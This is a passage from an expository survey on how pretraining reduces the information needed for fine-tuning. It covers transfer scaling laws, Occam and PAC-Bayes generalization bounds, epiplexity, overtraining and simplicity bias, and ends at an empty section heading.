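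Replacing half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages raised the constant from 19,000 to 210,000 and lowered the exponent of D_F to 0.096, while the exponent of N stayed the same. Pretraining on more closely related data saved more, as expected from the compression argument. The experiment covered only one target language, and Hernandez and colleagues did not tune the training settings for code or for small datasets.

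Pretraining could hurt performance when data was plentiful. Models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters of Python, and small pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much data as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare pretraining here to a bad set of starting weights. Better training settings might have fixed the problem, and larger models may behave differently.

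Later work has looked at how the saving depends on the amount of pretraining. On several image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the size of the pretraining dataset affected performance most, followed by the size of the model, with the amount of fine-tuning data having a fairly modest effect. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) used a language model with 2.8 billion weights and fitted its loss after p tokens of pretraining and f of fine-tuning with

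loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E.

E is the unpredictable part of the new data, and A, α and β are fitted constants. G, the transfer gap, is the part of the bracketed term that remains however long pretraining continues. If G is close to zero, more pretraining can keep reducing the need for fine-tuning data. If G is large, much of the new task can't be learned from this kind of pretraining data, and only fine-tuning data will help.

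## When a short description guarantees accuracy on new examples

The Occam bound is a theorem that uses the length of a model's description to bound the gap between its error on the training examples and its error on new ones. It makes precise the earlier argument that a small change leaves little room for memorising labels.

### From bits to a limit on error

A classifier's true error is the share of all examples from the source that it gets wrong, and its training error is the share of the n training examples that it gets wrong. If a single classifier is chosen before anyone sees the training examples, they serve as a random sample for judging it, like the people in an opinion poll. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples, the probability that the true error is more than 5 percentage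 points higher is at most 0.7%.

Training undermines this argument because it chooses a classifier for its accuracy on the sample. Someone who guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right, but if a million people guess, at least one probably will.

The solution is to count the candidates. Descriptions of L bits can specify at most 2^L classifiers, so the probability that any of them has a gap larger than ε is at most 2^L × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

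ε = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these classifiers, including whichever one training picks, has a true error at most ε above its training error. The formula also works when descriptions vary in length, provided no description is the beginning of another. Each L-bit description then gets a fraction 2^(−L) of the allowed failure probability δ, and these fractions add up to at most 1.

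At 95% confidence, keeping the gap to 10 points takes about 35 examples for each bit of description, plus 150.

### Worked cases

The 13 numbers that TinyLoRA trained on GSM8K take 16 bits each, so L is 208, and there are 7,500 training problems. With δ = 0.05,

ε = √((208 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 15,000) ≈ 0.099.

If the model solves 91% of the training problems, we can be 95% confident that it would solve at least 81% of new problems from the same source. This bound doesn't depend on the training method, so it applies to reinforcement learning too.

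| What the description contains | Bits | Examples | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 numbers at 16 bits | 208 | 7,500 | 9.9 points |
| 207 numbers at 32 bits | 6,624 | 3,700 | 78.8 points |
| 207 numbers at 4 bits | 828 | 3,700 | 27.9 points |
| 7.6 billion weights at 16 bits | 122 billion | 7,500 | over 100 points |

The second row is RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. A gap of 79 points is useless for a yes-or-no task, since random guessing is wrong only half the time. Rounding each number to 4 bits would reduce the gap to 28 points, if the model still fitted the training examples afterward.

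The bound depends on the number of bits, not the number of parameters, so a single parameter stored in 6,624 bits would give the same 79-point gap. In the bound from Aghajanyan and colleagues, the gap is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of trained parameters. This formula omits the precision of each parameter by treating it as a constant, but in this example precision changes the gap by a factor of almost three.

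The 208-bit description is enough to produce a model that solves math problems only if the receiver already has Qwen's pretrained weights, which serve as a shared codebook. The description in the last row has to include the whole network, so getting the 10-point guarantee would take more than four trillion math problems.

A guarantee of good performance doesn't show that fine-tuning helped. Leaving the model unchanged takes zero bits to describe, which reduces the gap between training accuracy and guaranteed accuracy to 1.4 points. If Qwen could already solve 88% of the training problems, the guaranteed score would be about 87% without fine-tuning and 81% with it.

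### Conditions, and how contamination breaks them

The examples have to be independent draws from one source. If the 7,500 problems were really 750 problems, each reworded ten times, the gap would be closer to 31 points than 10.

The code also has to be fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise a researcher could finish training and then define a code in which a single bit stands for the finished network. Less obvious choices, such as the random map that turns a few numbers into a change to all the weights, must also be fixed in advance. A researcher who tries 1,000 settings and keeps the best one has to add ten bits to the description to identify it.

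Finally, the fine-tuning examples must not have been in the pretraining data. The pretrained model is part of the decoder, and the proof treats the classifier that each description produces as fixed before the sample is drawn. Suppose a model memorised all 7,500 problems and their answers during pretraining. It gets every training problem right with no change to its weights, so the formula puts its true error at 1.4% or less, even though the model could be wrong on most new problems. The formula doesn't count the information about the answers that is already in the weights.

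The guarantee still holds if the model was pretrained on other examples from the same source. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) explains that the pretrained model must be independent of the particular sample, but not of the distribution it comes from. Pretraining on that distribution is why a small change to the model is enough. The similar problems in Qwen's pretraining data therefore don't affect the guarantee, but if they include GSM8K's own training problems, the 10-point figure no longer holds.

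Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, faced the same problem with prompts as the descriptions. An AI agent searched for good ways to train models on eight datasets, checking its progress on a validation set. A fresh agent then received the training data and a summary of the best strategy in at most 32 tokens, but had no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the first agent's performance or did better. When they instead gave the first agent the validation examples and told it to maximise its score by any means, it overfitted badly in 38 of 102 cases. In all 38 of those cases, a fresh agent with a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the score.

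However, if the agents' language model had memorised the validation data in pretraining, the agents could have used information about that data that was not in the prompt. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the first agent improved only gradually and very short prompts worked less well. They acknowledge that testing on data collected after the model's training cutoff would be better.

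### Bounds for real networks

For a long time, bounds of this kind were vacuous for large networks, meaning no better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first non-vacuous ones at a practical scale by compressing trained networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the bound limited the error to 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

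In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) got much lower limits on error by training networks in a random subspace, rounding the trained numbers to a few levels and compressing the result with arithmetic coding. They also tested whether starting from a network already trained on other images helped.

| Task | Limit on error, from scratch | Limit on error, after earlier training | Earlier training data |
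|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11.6% | 9.0% | SVHN (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 32.8% | 28.2% | CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 35.1% | ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 81.3% | ImageNet |

Earlier training lowered the limit on every task, as the compression argument predicts. The limit was 100% with shuffled labels, because any network that fitted them took more bits to describe than the labels did. The paper doesn't describe the earlier training as self-supervised, so these results support the argument for pretraining in general rather than for pretraining on unlabelled data.

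Lotfi and colleagues also note that such a bound constrains only the step from the starting network to the final one. They lowered the CIFAR-10 limit to 16.6% by training the starting network on part of CIFAR-10 and computing the bound on the rest. In the extreme case, all the learning happens while training the starting network, and the bound is just an ordinary test on held-out examples. Likewise, a short description of a fine-tuned model explains why fine-tuning didn't overfit, but not how the pretrained model came to be useful.

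Other work applies the bounds to pretraining itself. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated documents or long sequences as the examples. One of their limits was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing, but the models were so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens instead, giving them 1.2 trillion data points. That was enough for a non-vacuous bound on Llama 2 70B, whose weights take up about 140 billion bits at two bits each. However, this guarantee is narrower, because it covers new continuations of passages in the training data but not new passages.

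A newer way of compressing models gives bounds that improve as the models grow. In *Requential Coding* (2026), for models trained on two billion tokens, the upper bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token (about 2.2 to 2.0 bits) as model size grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Bounds based on rounding the weights of ordinary models got worse with size.

Lamb and colleagues ran the closest test of small changes to a pretrained model. They used a version of TinyLoRA to fine-tune five guardrail models, which judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In the smallest setting for an 8-billion-weight model, training sets one number in each of 32 layers. At two bits per number plus 16 bits for a shared scale, the whole change takes 80 bits. By the simple formula above, that limits the gap to about 19 points even with the 792 examples in their smallest dataset.

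On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, the upper limit on the error for the small changes was between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the model. Ordinary LoRA adapters needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and their limit was 100%. Their test errors were still 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, so a weak guarantee is not evidence that a model is bad. With so many examples, even a 500-bit change adds only about 2.5 points to the limit, so most of the limit for the small changes comes from mistakes on the training examples.

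These results also depend on the guardrail models not having been trained on these datasets. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any such overlap, but that doesn't rule it out. The models had also already learned to judge safety, so the 80 bits measure an adjustment to an existing skill.

*Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures, argues that a bound can be numerically tight without explaining why a network generalizes. When a compressed network makes many more training errors than the original, the bound may mostly reflect the quality of the compression. The measured complexity also stayed almost flat as the training set grew. This is a good objection to using the bounds to explain why ordinary networks generalize, but it has less force against a guarantee for a TinyLoRA model, because the compressed model is the one people use.

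### Prequential regret

Most networks don't come with a short description, so Yang and colleagues estimate a network's complexity from its training run. They use prequential regret, which is the prequential code length minus the final network's code length for the same labels. This regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, so a low regret should go with a small gap between training and test performance.

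They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth, batch size and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in error, compared with 0.08 for an established estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data. Results for 99 networks on CIFAR-100 were similar, apart from three that had barely learned the task and had negative regret. All the networks were image classifiers of one general design and none were pretrained, so it is unknown whether regret would predict the gap as well for a fine-tuned language model.

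Yang and colleagues also derive a formal guarantee from the regret, for a fixed set of test examples, but it is too weak to use in practice, so the correlation is the useful result. The guarantee's formula includes the number of bits needed to specify which examples were used for training, which is about 39,000 with 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples. That is enough to pick out the one split in which a classifier's 10,000 mistakes all land in the test set, so the formula can never rule out a test error of 100%.

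### Why the guarantee does not cover changed data

All these guarantees apply to new data from the same source. Lamb and colleagues note that if the chatbot, its instructions or the mix of users' questions changes, the bound must be recomputed on a labelled sample from the new source.

A short description doesn't help when new examples come from a different source, because a rule based on a spurious feature can also be short. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background rule took 50 bits and the animal rule took 200. Suppose both rules fit all of 10,000 training photographs. The Occam bound then limits the true error to 4.3% for the background rule and 8.4% for the animal rule. Both limits hold for new photographs from the same source, and the background rule has the lower limit even though it fails on cows on a beach.

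## What pretraining has to learn for later tasks to become cheap

Two pretrained models can predict their training data equally well and still differ in how well they adapt to a later task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text from a random grammar. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained two transformers of the same size. One was trained in the ordinary way and reached a loss of 3.204. The other had an extra objective designed to make it less useful for later tasks, and reached 3.206. A simple classifier recovered a grammatical category from the first network's representation 89.9% of the time and from the second's 83.1% of the time. Given the exact correct probabilities instead of a network's representation, the classifier was right only 71.2% of the time.

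This can happen in a language of brackets. Every sentence has as many opening as closing brackets, and the network has to fill in one that is hidden. One solution uses two neurons to count the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Another memorises the answers using a large number of random features. Both fill every gap correctly, so they compress the sentences equally well. If the later task is to count the imbalance in an arbitrary string of brackets, only the first network has already learned to do it. A solution is flat if the loss rises only slowly when the weights change, and Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest perfect solution is one that transfers.

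So the amount of information a model needs to learn a later task depends on how much structure it has taken from the pretraining data and how its weights represent that structure, as well as on the size of the compressed file.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures the amount of structure. It starts from the two-part code and adds a time limit, T. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, take the one that minimises

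length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. The length of this best program is the epiplexity of X. The second term is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to a learner with that much computation. The encrypted module in the earlier example therefore has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

The next example compares three files of a million symbols. There are 256 possible symbols, so an untrained model needs 8 bits for each.

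| Data | Loss per symbol during training | Structure left in the model | Unpredictable remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | stays at 8 bits | 0 | 8 million bits |
| One phrase, repeated | falls evenly from 8 to 0 over the first 1,000 symbols | 4,000 bits | 0 |
| Varied text | falls evenly from 8 to 3 over the whole file | 2.5 million bits | 3 million bits |

A random file contains more information in the ordinary sense than a repeated phrase or varied text, but there is nothing in it to learn. A model learns the repeated phrase quickly and then has nothing more to learn from it. Its loss keeps falling only on the varied text, because each regularity it picks up helps it predict later symbols.

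Finzi and colleagues found the same three patterns using cellular automata, rows of black and white cells updated at each step by a fixed rule, which is a table of eight entries. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the loss fell almost at once. With rule 30, which is chaotic, it never fell. With rule 54, which produces shapes that move and collide, it fell slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two. All three datasets come from equally short programs, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

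### Estimating it from the loss curve

Each figure in the table's third column is the area between the loss curve and its final level. It is the pretraining counterpart of excess description length, which measures the same kind of area for a task's labels. A large area is undesirable in fine-tuning but desirable in pretraining, because pretraining happens once and many tasks can share what it stores. Suppose ten tasks all need the 10,000-bit grammar module from the earlier example, plus 200 bits each of their own. Learning them separately takes 102,000 bits. If pretraining learns the module once and each task then needs about 220 bits, the total is about 12,200 bits.

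If the loss on a large dataset follows a power law, E + (D₀/D)^β after D tokens, the area can be worked out exactly for a model large enough that its size is no constraint:

area = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

When β is 0.3, doubling the data increases the structure in the model by about 62%, so the total keeps growing but each additional token contributes less.

Like the earlier estimate of the saving from pretraining, this one subtracts one upper bound from another, so it is not a bound. It also relies on an argument that a short program for the weights exists, which doesn't guarantee that the program runs within the time limit. Requential coding avoids both problems. A student network trains on samples from a teacher network, and the receiver has an identical copy of the student, so sending each sample takes about as many bits as the gap between the student's predictions and the teacher's.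 This gives an explicit code for the student. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods rank similar datasets in much the same order, and requential coding is two to ten times slower.

High epiplexity can also mean that the model has missed a simpler solution. In another experiment with rule 54, models trained with little compute learned a growing collection of facts about the moving shapes. Above a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably by learning the rule itself, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where the equivalent would be simulating the underlying physics, which takes more compute than anyone has.

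### Whether more structure helps later tasks

The order of the data can change how much a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Working out the position only requires applying the moves in order, whereas working out the moves from the position requires inferring how the game could have got there. The position-first format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, though the difference vanished when the models had little computation.

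After fine-tuning, the models trained on the second format were clearly better at judging which side had the advantage, but equally good at chess puzzles. Their better judgment fits the idea that they had learned more about positions, but practice with the format could also explain it, because only these models had to read a written position and use it to predict what came next.

Epiplexity varies much more between different kinds of data. Finzi and colleagues compared three datasets using the same amount of computation. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Text also ranked first and images last in estimates for a trillion tokens, based on published scaling laws. Encoding images as coarser visual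 units instead of pixels raised their epiplexity considerably, perhaps because training could then focus on what the pictures showed. This ranking may help explain why pretraining on text has proved useful for so many other tasks, but comparing a few datasets does little to test that explanation.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They trained a separate model with 124 million weights on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a standard text collection: scientific papers from arXiv, code from GitHub, medical papers from PubMed, Wikipedia, and general web pages. Epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge (p = 0.05). With only five points, one unusual domain could change the result a lot, and the domains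 also differ in how closely their subject matter resembles the tests.

They then used epiplexity to choose the data. Their method, EpiSelect, repeatedly forecasts which source of text would add the most epiplexity and samples more from it. They compared it with ADO, an earlier method that favours sources on which the loss is falling quickly, and with sampling in proportion to the size of each source. The averages over ten tests, with three training runs each, were as follows:

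| Model size | Proportional sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The gain over ADO is 0.1 points for the smaller model, which is within the variation between runs, and 0.5 points for the larger one. The models were tested without fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a larger area in pretraining leads to smaller areas later. Testing this would require measuring how many bits or labels each model needs to learn new tasks.

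In a further experiment, which did include fine-tuning, Su and colleagues trained a text generator to produce whatever most increased the epiplexity of another model's training data. Training GPT-2 on the output raised its average score after fine-tuning on seven language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7. But output from an untrained copy of the generator raised it to 76.0, and most of the gain came from one task on which the original model's score varied widely between runs. Su and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

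Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts structure of any kind, and a model may learn a great deal that is irrelevant to a particular task. Even a perfect measure of epiplexity would not distinguish relevant structure from irrelevant structure.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its free energy

Epiplexity compares datasets, so it is of little help in choosing between two networks that have learned the same data in different ways. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose a criterion for that choice. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights.) A checkpoint is easy to adapt, they argue, if many of the weight settings close to it do well on the new task. To measure this, they borrow a quantity from Bayesian statistics called free energy:

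F = −log ∫ exp(−m K(w)) φ(w) dw.

The integral covers the weights w near the checkpoint, K(w) is the loss on the new task relative to the best possible predictions, m is the number of examples in the new task, and φ weights the possible settings. The more good settings there are nearby, the lower the free energy. When m is large, F is approximately

m × K + λ × log m,

where K is now the lowest loss in the neighbourhood and λ measures the network's complexity there. This resembles a two-part code, with one term for the errors and one for the model. In a well-behaved statistical model with d parameters, λ would be d/2, as in the classical formula for description length.

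A checkpoint with a worse loss can therefore be the better choice when labels are scarce, because simplicity (a lower λ) then counts for more. Suppose checkpoint A can reach a loss of 0.10 and has a λ of 60, while checkpoint B can reach 0.15 and has a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples and natural logarithms, the totals are about 514 for A and 495 for B, so B is preferable. With 10,000 examples, they are about 1,553 for A and 1,961 for B, so A is preferable.

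People who pretrain a model usually don't have the later task's data, so Munn and Wei calculate free energy on the pretraining data instead. They prove that this value sets an upper limit on the free energy on the later task, provided the network is no more complex on that task than in pretraining and the pretraining data cover everything in the later data. If a model has seen only horses and the new task involves only cars, the limit is infinite.

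They tested the criterion by pretraining image classifiers on 64 classes of small photographs and fine-tuning them on 20 others. The networks differed in learning rate (the size of each weight update), batch size and momentum. Their pretraining losses were often almost the same, but their free energies differed. Lower free energy went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning and −0.89 for tasks with five classes and five examples of each. The best rival measure reached −0.77 and −0.44, respectively. The networks were all small and learned from labelled images, so the result may not extend to self-supervised language models. Free energy is still very hard to compute for models with tens of billions of weights.

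### When longer pretraining does harm

Even if pretraining stores structure for later use, more of it can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was no better than a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

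These checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was still falling, so they differed in more than the amount of data. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The 30-million-weight models again became easier to damage with longer pretraining. When they tuned the learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, very long pretraining eventually worsened the models' predictions of ordinary web text in four cases and their performance on the new task in two.

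They explain this by progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same disturbance to the weights does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. This held even when the disturbance was random noise. They show why in a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ², but noise can then disrupt that feature, which adds an error of 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning them makes the disturbed network worse.

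The effect did not appear in 7-billion-weight models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so larger models might need longer pretraining before it appears.

Developers usually lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, which improves the model's predictions, but later work attributes much of the problem to this step. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Sharpness also stayed flat during that time, then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In one of the models, SmolLM3, fine-tuning began to erase much more of the model's earlier ability at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate also doesn't fully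 explain the results for the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, since it fell to zero in all of them and the longer runs still did worse.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without decaying the learning rate. These models could look worse at the end of pretraining than models pretrained with decay, but they consistently did better after fine-tuning, even when pretraining was very long.

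Springer's group has since tested flatness directly. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for how much a small change Δ in the weights raises the pretraining loss:

increase ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ.

‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Sharpness-aware minimisation aims to reduce the curvature by looking for weights whose loss stays low after a small change chosen to raise it. When a 60-million-weight model was fine-tuned on code, pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with this method instead of 0.5 without it, and performance on the code was equal. The advantage remained when comparing models with the same pretraining loss, so it was not just a result of slower learning.

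They also applied the method to OLMo-2-1B for only the last 50 billion tokens of its training. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 42.9, slightly below the standard version's 43.2, but it lost 31% less of its general ability when fine-tuned on mathematics. It showed no such benefit when fine-tuned on music data. Watts and colleagues have not yet tested the method with reinforcement learning or adapters, which produced the smallest changes described earlier.

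## How pretraining changes which features are cheap to use

Many tasks have more than one solution that fits the training labels, and pretraining may reduce the information needed to learn some of them more than others. Suppose a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. "The nurse thanked the driver after the trip" implies "The nurse thanked the driver" but not "The driver thanked the nurse", although it contains all the words in both. A model could solve the task by working out what the sentences mean or by counting the words they share. If the second sentence usually follows in training pairs that share many words, both methods will score well.

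Robust and spurious features are both properties of the input that predict the label in the training data, but only robust features still predict it when the data change. If new pairs reuse the same words in a different order, meaning still predicts the label and word overlap doesn't, so meaning is robust and overlap is spurious. Whether a feature is robust depends on how the data change. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, overlap predicts the label as well as it did before.

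### Simplicity bias

Networks trained from scratch tend to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn, which researchers call simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme this bias can be. They stacked handwritten digits on photographs, with a 0 above a car in one class and a 1 above a truck in the other, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling the photographs did not change their answers. One of the networks could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

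The bias can lower accuracy even on new data from the same source. In another dataset from the 2020 study, a simple feature predicted 95% of the labels and several more complex features predicted all of them. Small networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples, although they scored 100% when the experimenters removed that feature. The study deliberately used features that differed greatly in difficulty, so its results show how strong the bias can be rather than its usual strength. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

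Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain simplicity bias with a two-part code, which favours a simple but less accurate rule when there are few labels and a more accurate one when there are many. They trained networks from scratch on images in which the shape of a digit, its colour and a watermark all helped predict the label. They used the code to predict how many examples networks would need before switching from one feature to another. Across versions of the task, these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual switching points.

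More data did not always make the networks more robust. As the training data grew, the networks in one set-up switched from using colour, which was spurious, to shape, which was robust. In the other set-up, they switched from shape to the watermarks, which were spurious and harder to learn but predicted the training labels better.

### The reordering hypothesis

The hypothesis is that pretraining changes this competition by reducing the information needed to use some features more than others. This could change which features need the least information, and fine-tuning would then make the model rely on those that need little and fit the labels. Pretraining would therefore favour a robust feature only if it reduced the information needed for that feature more than for the spurious features competing with it.

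In the sentence task, suppose the overlap rule takes 50 bits to describe and gets 90% of the labels right, while the meaning rule takes 2,000 bits and gets all of them right. Correcting the overlap rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the meaning rule gives a shorter total description only with more than about 4,160 labels.

| | Overlap rule | Meaning rule | Labels needed to favour meaning |
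|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 50 bits | 2,000 bits | about 4,160 |
| Pretraining mostly helps with meaning | 40 bits | 200 bits | about 340 |
| Pretraining mostly helps with overlap | 10 bits | 1,990 bits | about 4,220 |

In the last row, pretraining reduces the information needed to learn both rules, yet the robust meaning rule needs slightly more labels than before to be favoured. If the overlap rule also fitted every label, no number of labels would be enough to favour the meaning rule. Pretraining would then have to make the meaning rule need less information than the overlap rule, as with the animals and backgrounds in the earlier example of cows and camels.

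Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data reduces the information a network needs to learn the robust solution, so it can learn that solution from fewer labels. They did not test this, and their suggestion does not cover how pretraining affects spurious features. Predicting text also trains a network to notice repeated words, so pretraining could make word overlap easier to learn too. Only experiments on real language models can show whether pretraining reduces the information needed more for the robust solution or for the spurious ones.

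### An exact model of feature costs

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the effect of pretraining on each feature in a diagonal linear network. This very simple type of network multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight is the product of two trained numbers, one in each layer, with a second pair of numbers to handle negative weights. Both layers first train on one task. The experimenter then resets the second layer to a fixed size γ and trains both layers on a new task.

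Many sets of weights may fit the new labels exactly. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning ends at the set with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for giving a feature the weight β is

q(β) = (s/4) × [1 − √(1 + (2β/s)²) + (2β/s) × arcsinh(2β/s)].

The function arcsinh grows roughly like a logarithm. The quantity s depends on b, the weight that the feature had at the end of pretraining:

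s = 2c(1 + λ) × (1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ².

Here c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, and λ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the first layer starts out larger than the second. The penalty describes where gradient descent ends up from a given starting point, and isn't added to the loss.

If the new task needs a weight of 1 on some feature, and c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the penalty is about 1.81 when pretraining did not use that feature (b = 0, s = 0.04). The penalty falls to 0.23 when pretraining gave the feature a weight of 1 (s ≈ 2.02).

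The reason lies in the first layer. After pretraining, its number for the used feature is about 1.0, compared with 0.14 for the unused one. Both second-layer numbers restart at zero, and each grows at a rate proportional to its feature's first-layer number. A feature's weight is the product of its two numbers, so at the start of fine-tuning, the weight on the used feature grows about 50 times as fast for the same error.

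Anguita and colleagues use the model to study accuracy on new examples from the same source, but the formulas also apply to a choice between a robust and a spurious feature. Suppose meaning and overlap are two inputs that always agree in the fine-tuning data, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels. Of these, the weights proportional to s have the lowest total penalty.

| Weight on meaning after pretraining | Weight on overlap after pretraining | Share of the final weight on meaning |
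|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |

In the last row, pretraining cuts the penalty for a weight of 1 on meaning, the robust feature, from 1.81 to 0.23, but it cuts the penalty for the same weight on overlap to 0.12. When the two features disagree on a new pair, the network follows overlap despite the reduced penalty on meaning.

The model leaves out an important part of the problem, which is that a real network has to compute meaning from the words. This is why we would expect meaning to start at a disadvantage. In the model, every feature is a ready-made input, so meaning is no harder to use than overlap even without pretraining.

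### When pretraining has no effect

The values of c, λ and γ determine whether the penalty depends strongly on pretraining or hardly at all, and whether it favours solutions that use few features or many. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, splitting a weight evenly between two equivalent features halves the penalty, so fine-tuning spreads the weight out. If it is proportional to the size of the weight, splitting saves nothing, and fine-tuning tends to find solutions that use few features. Anguita and colleagues call the first kind of training "lazy", because the network mostly keeps the features it has, and the second "rich", because it continues to learn features.

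| Regime | Penalty | Settings that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, depends on pretraining | close to β²/\|b\| | small c, λ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | close to β² | large c or large γ |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | close to \|β\| | λ near −1, small γ |
| Rich, depends on pretraining | in between | small c and γ, intermediate λ |

If c is 100 instead of 0.01, the starting weights are so large that pretraining barely changes them, and the penalties for the used and unused features are almost identical. If λ is close to −1, pretraining mostly changes the second layer, and the reset discards what that layer learned. At λ = −0.99, with the other settings as before, the penalty is 4.11 for the unused feature and 2.15 for the used one, a ratio of about two, compared with nearly eight at λ = 0. But pretraining can still break an exact tie between features. With γ at zero,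 λ cancels out of the shares in the earlier table, so meaning still gets 98% of the weight in the second row.

No setting maximizes both the preference for pretrained features and the preference for few features. The best compromise depends on how much the features used by the pretraining task and the new task overlap. When both tasks use the same features, the lazy regime that depends on pretraining gives the lowest error. When they share none, the rich regime that ignores pretraining does better. The intermediate regime is best when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features, which is probably the usual case for a language model.

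### Checks on larger networks

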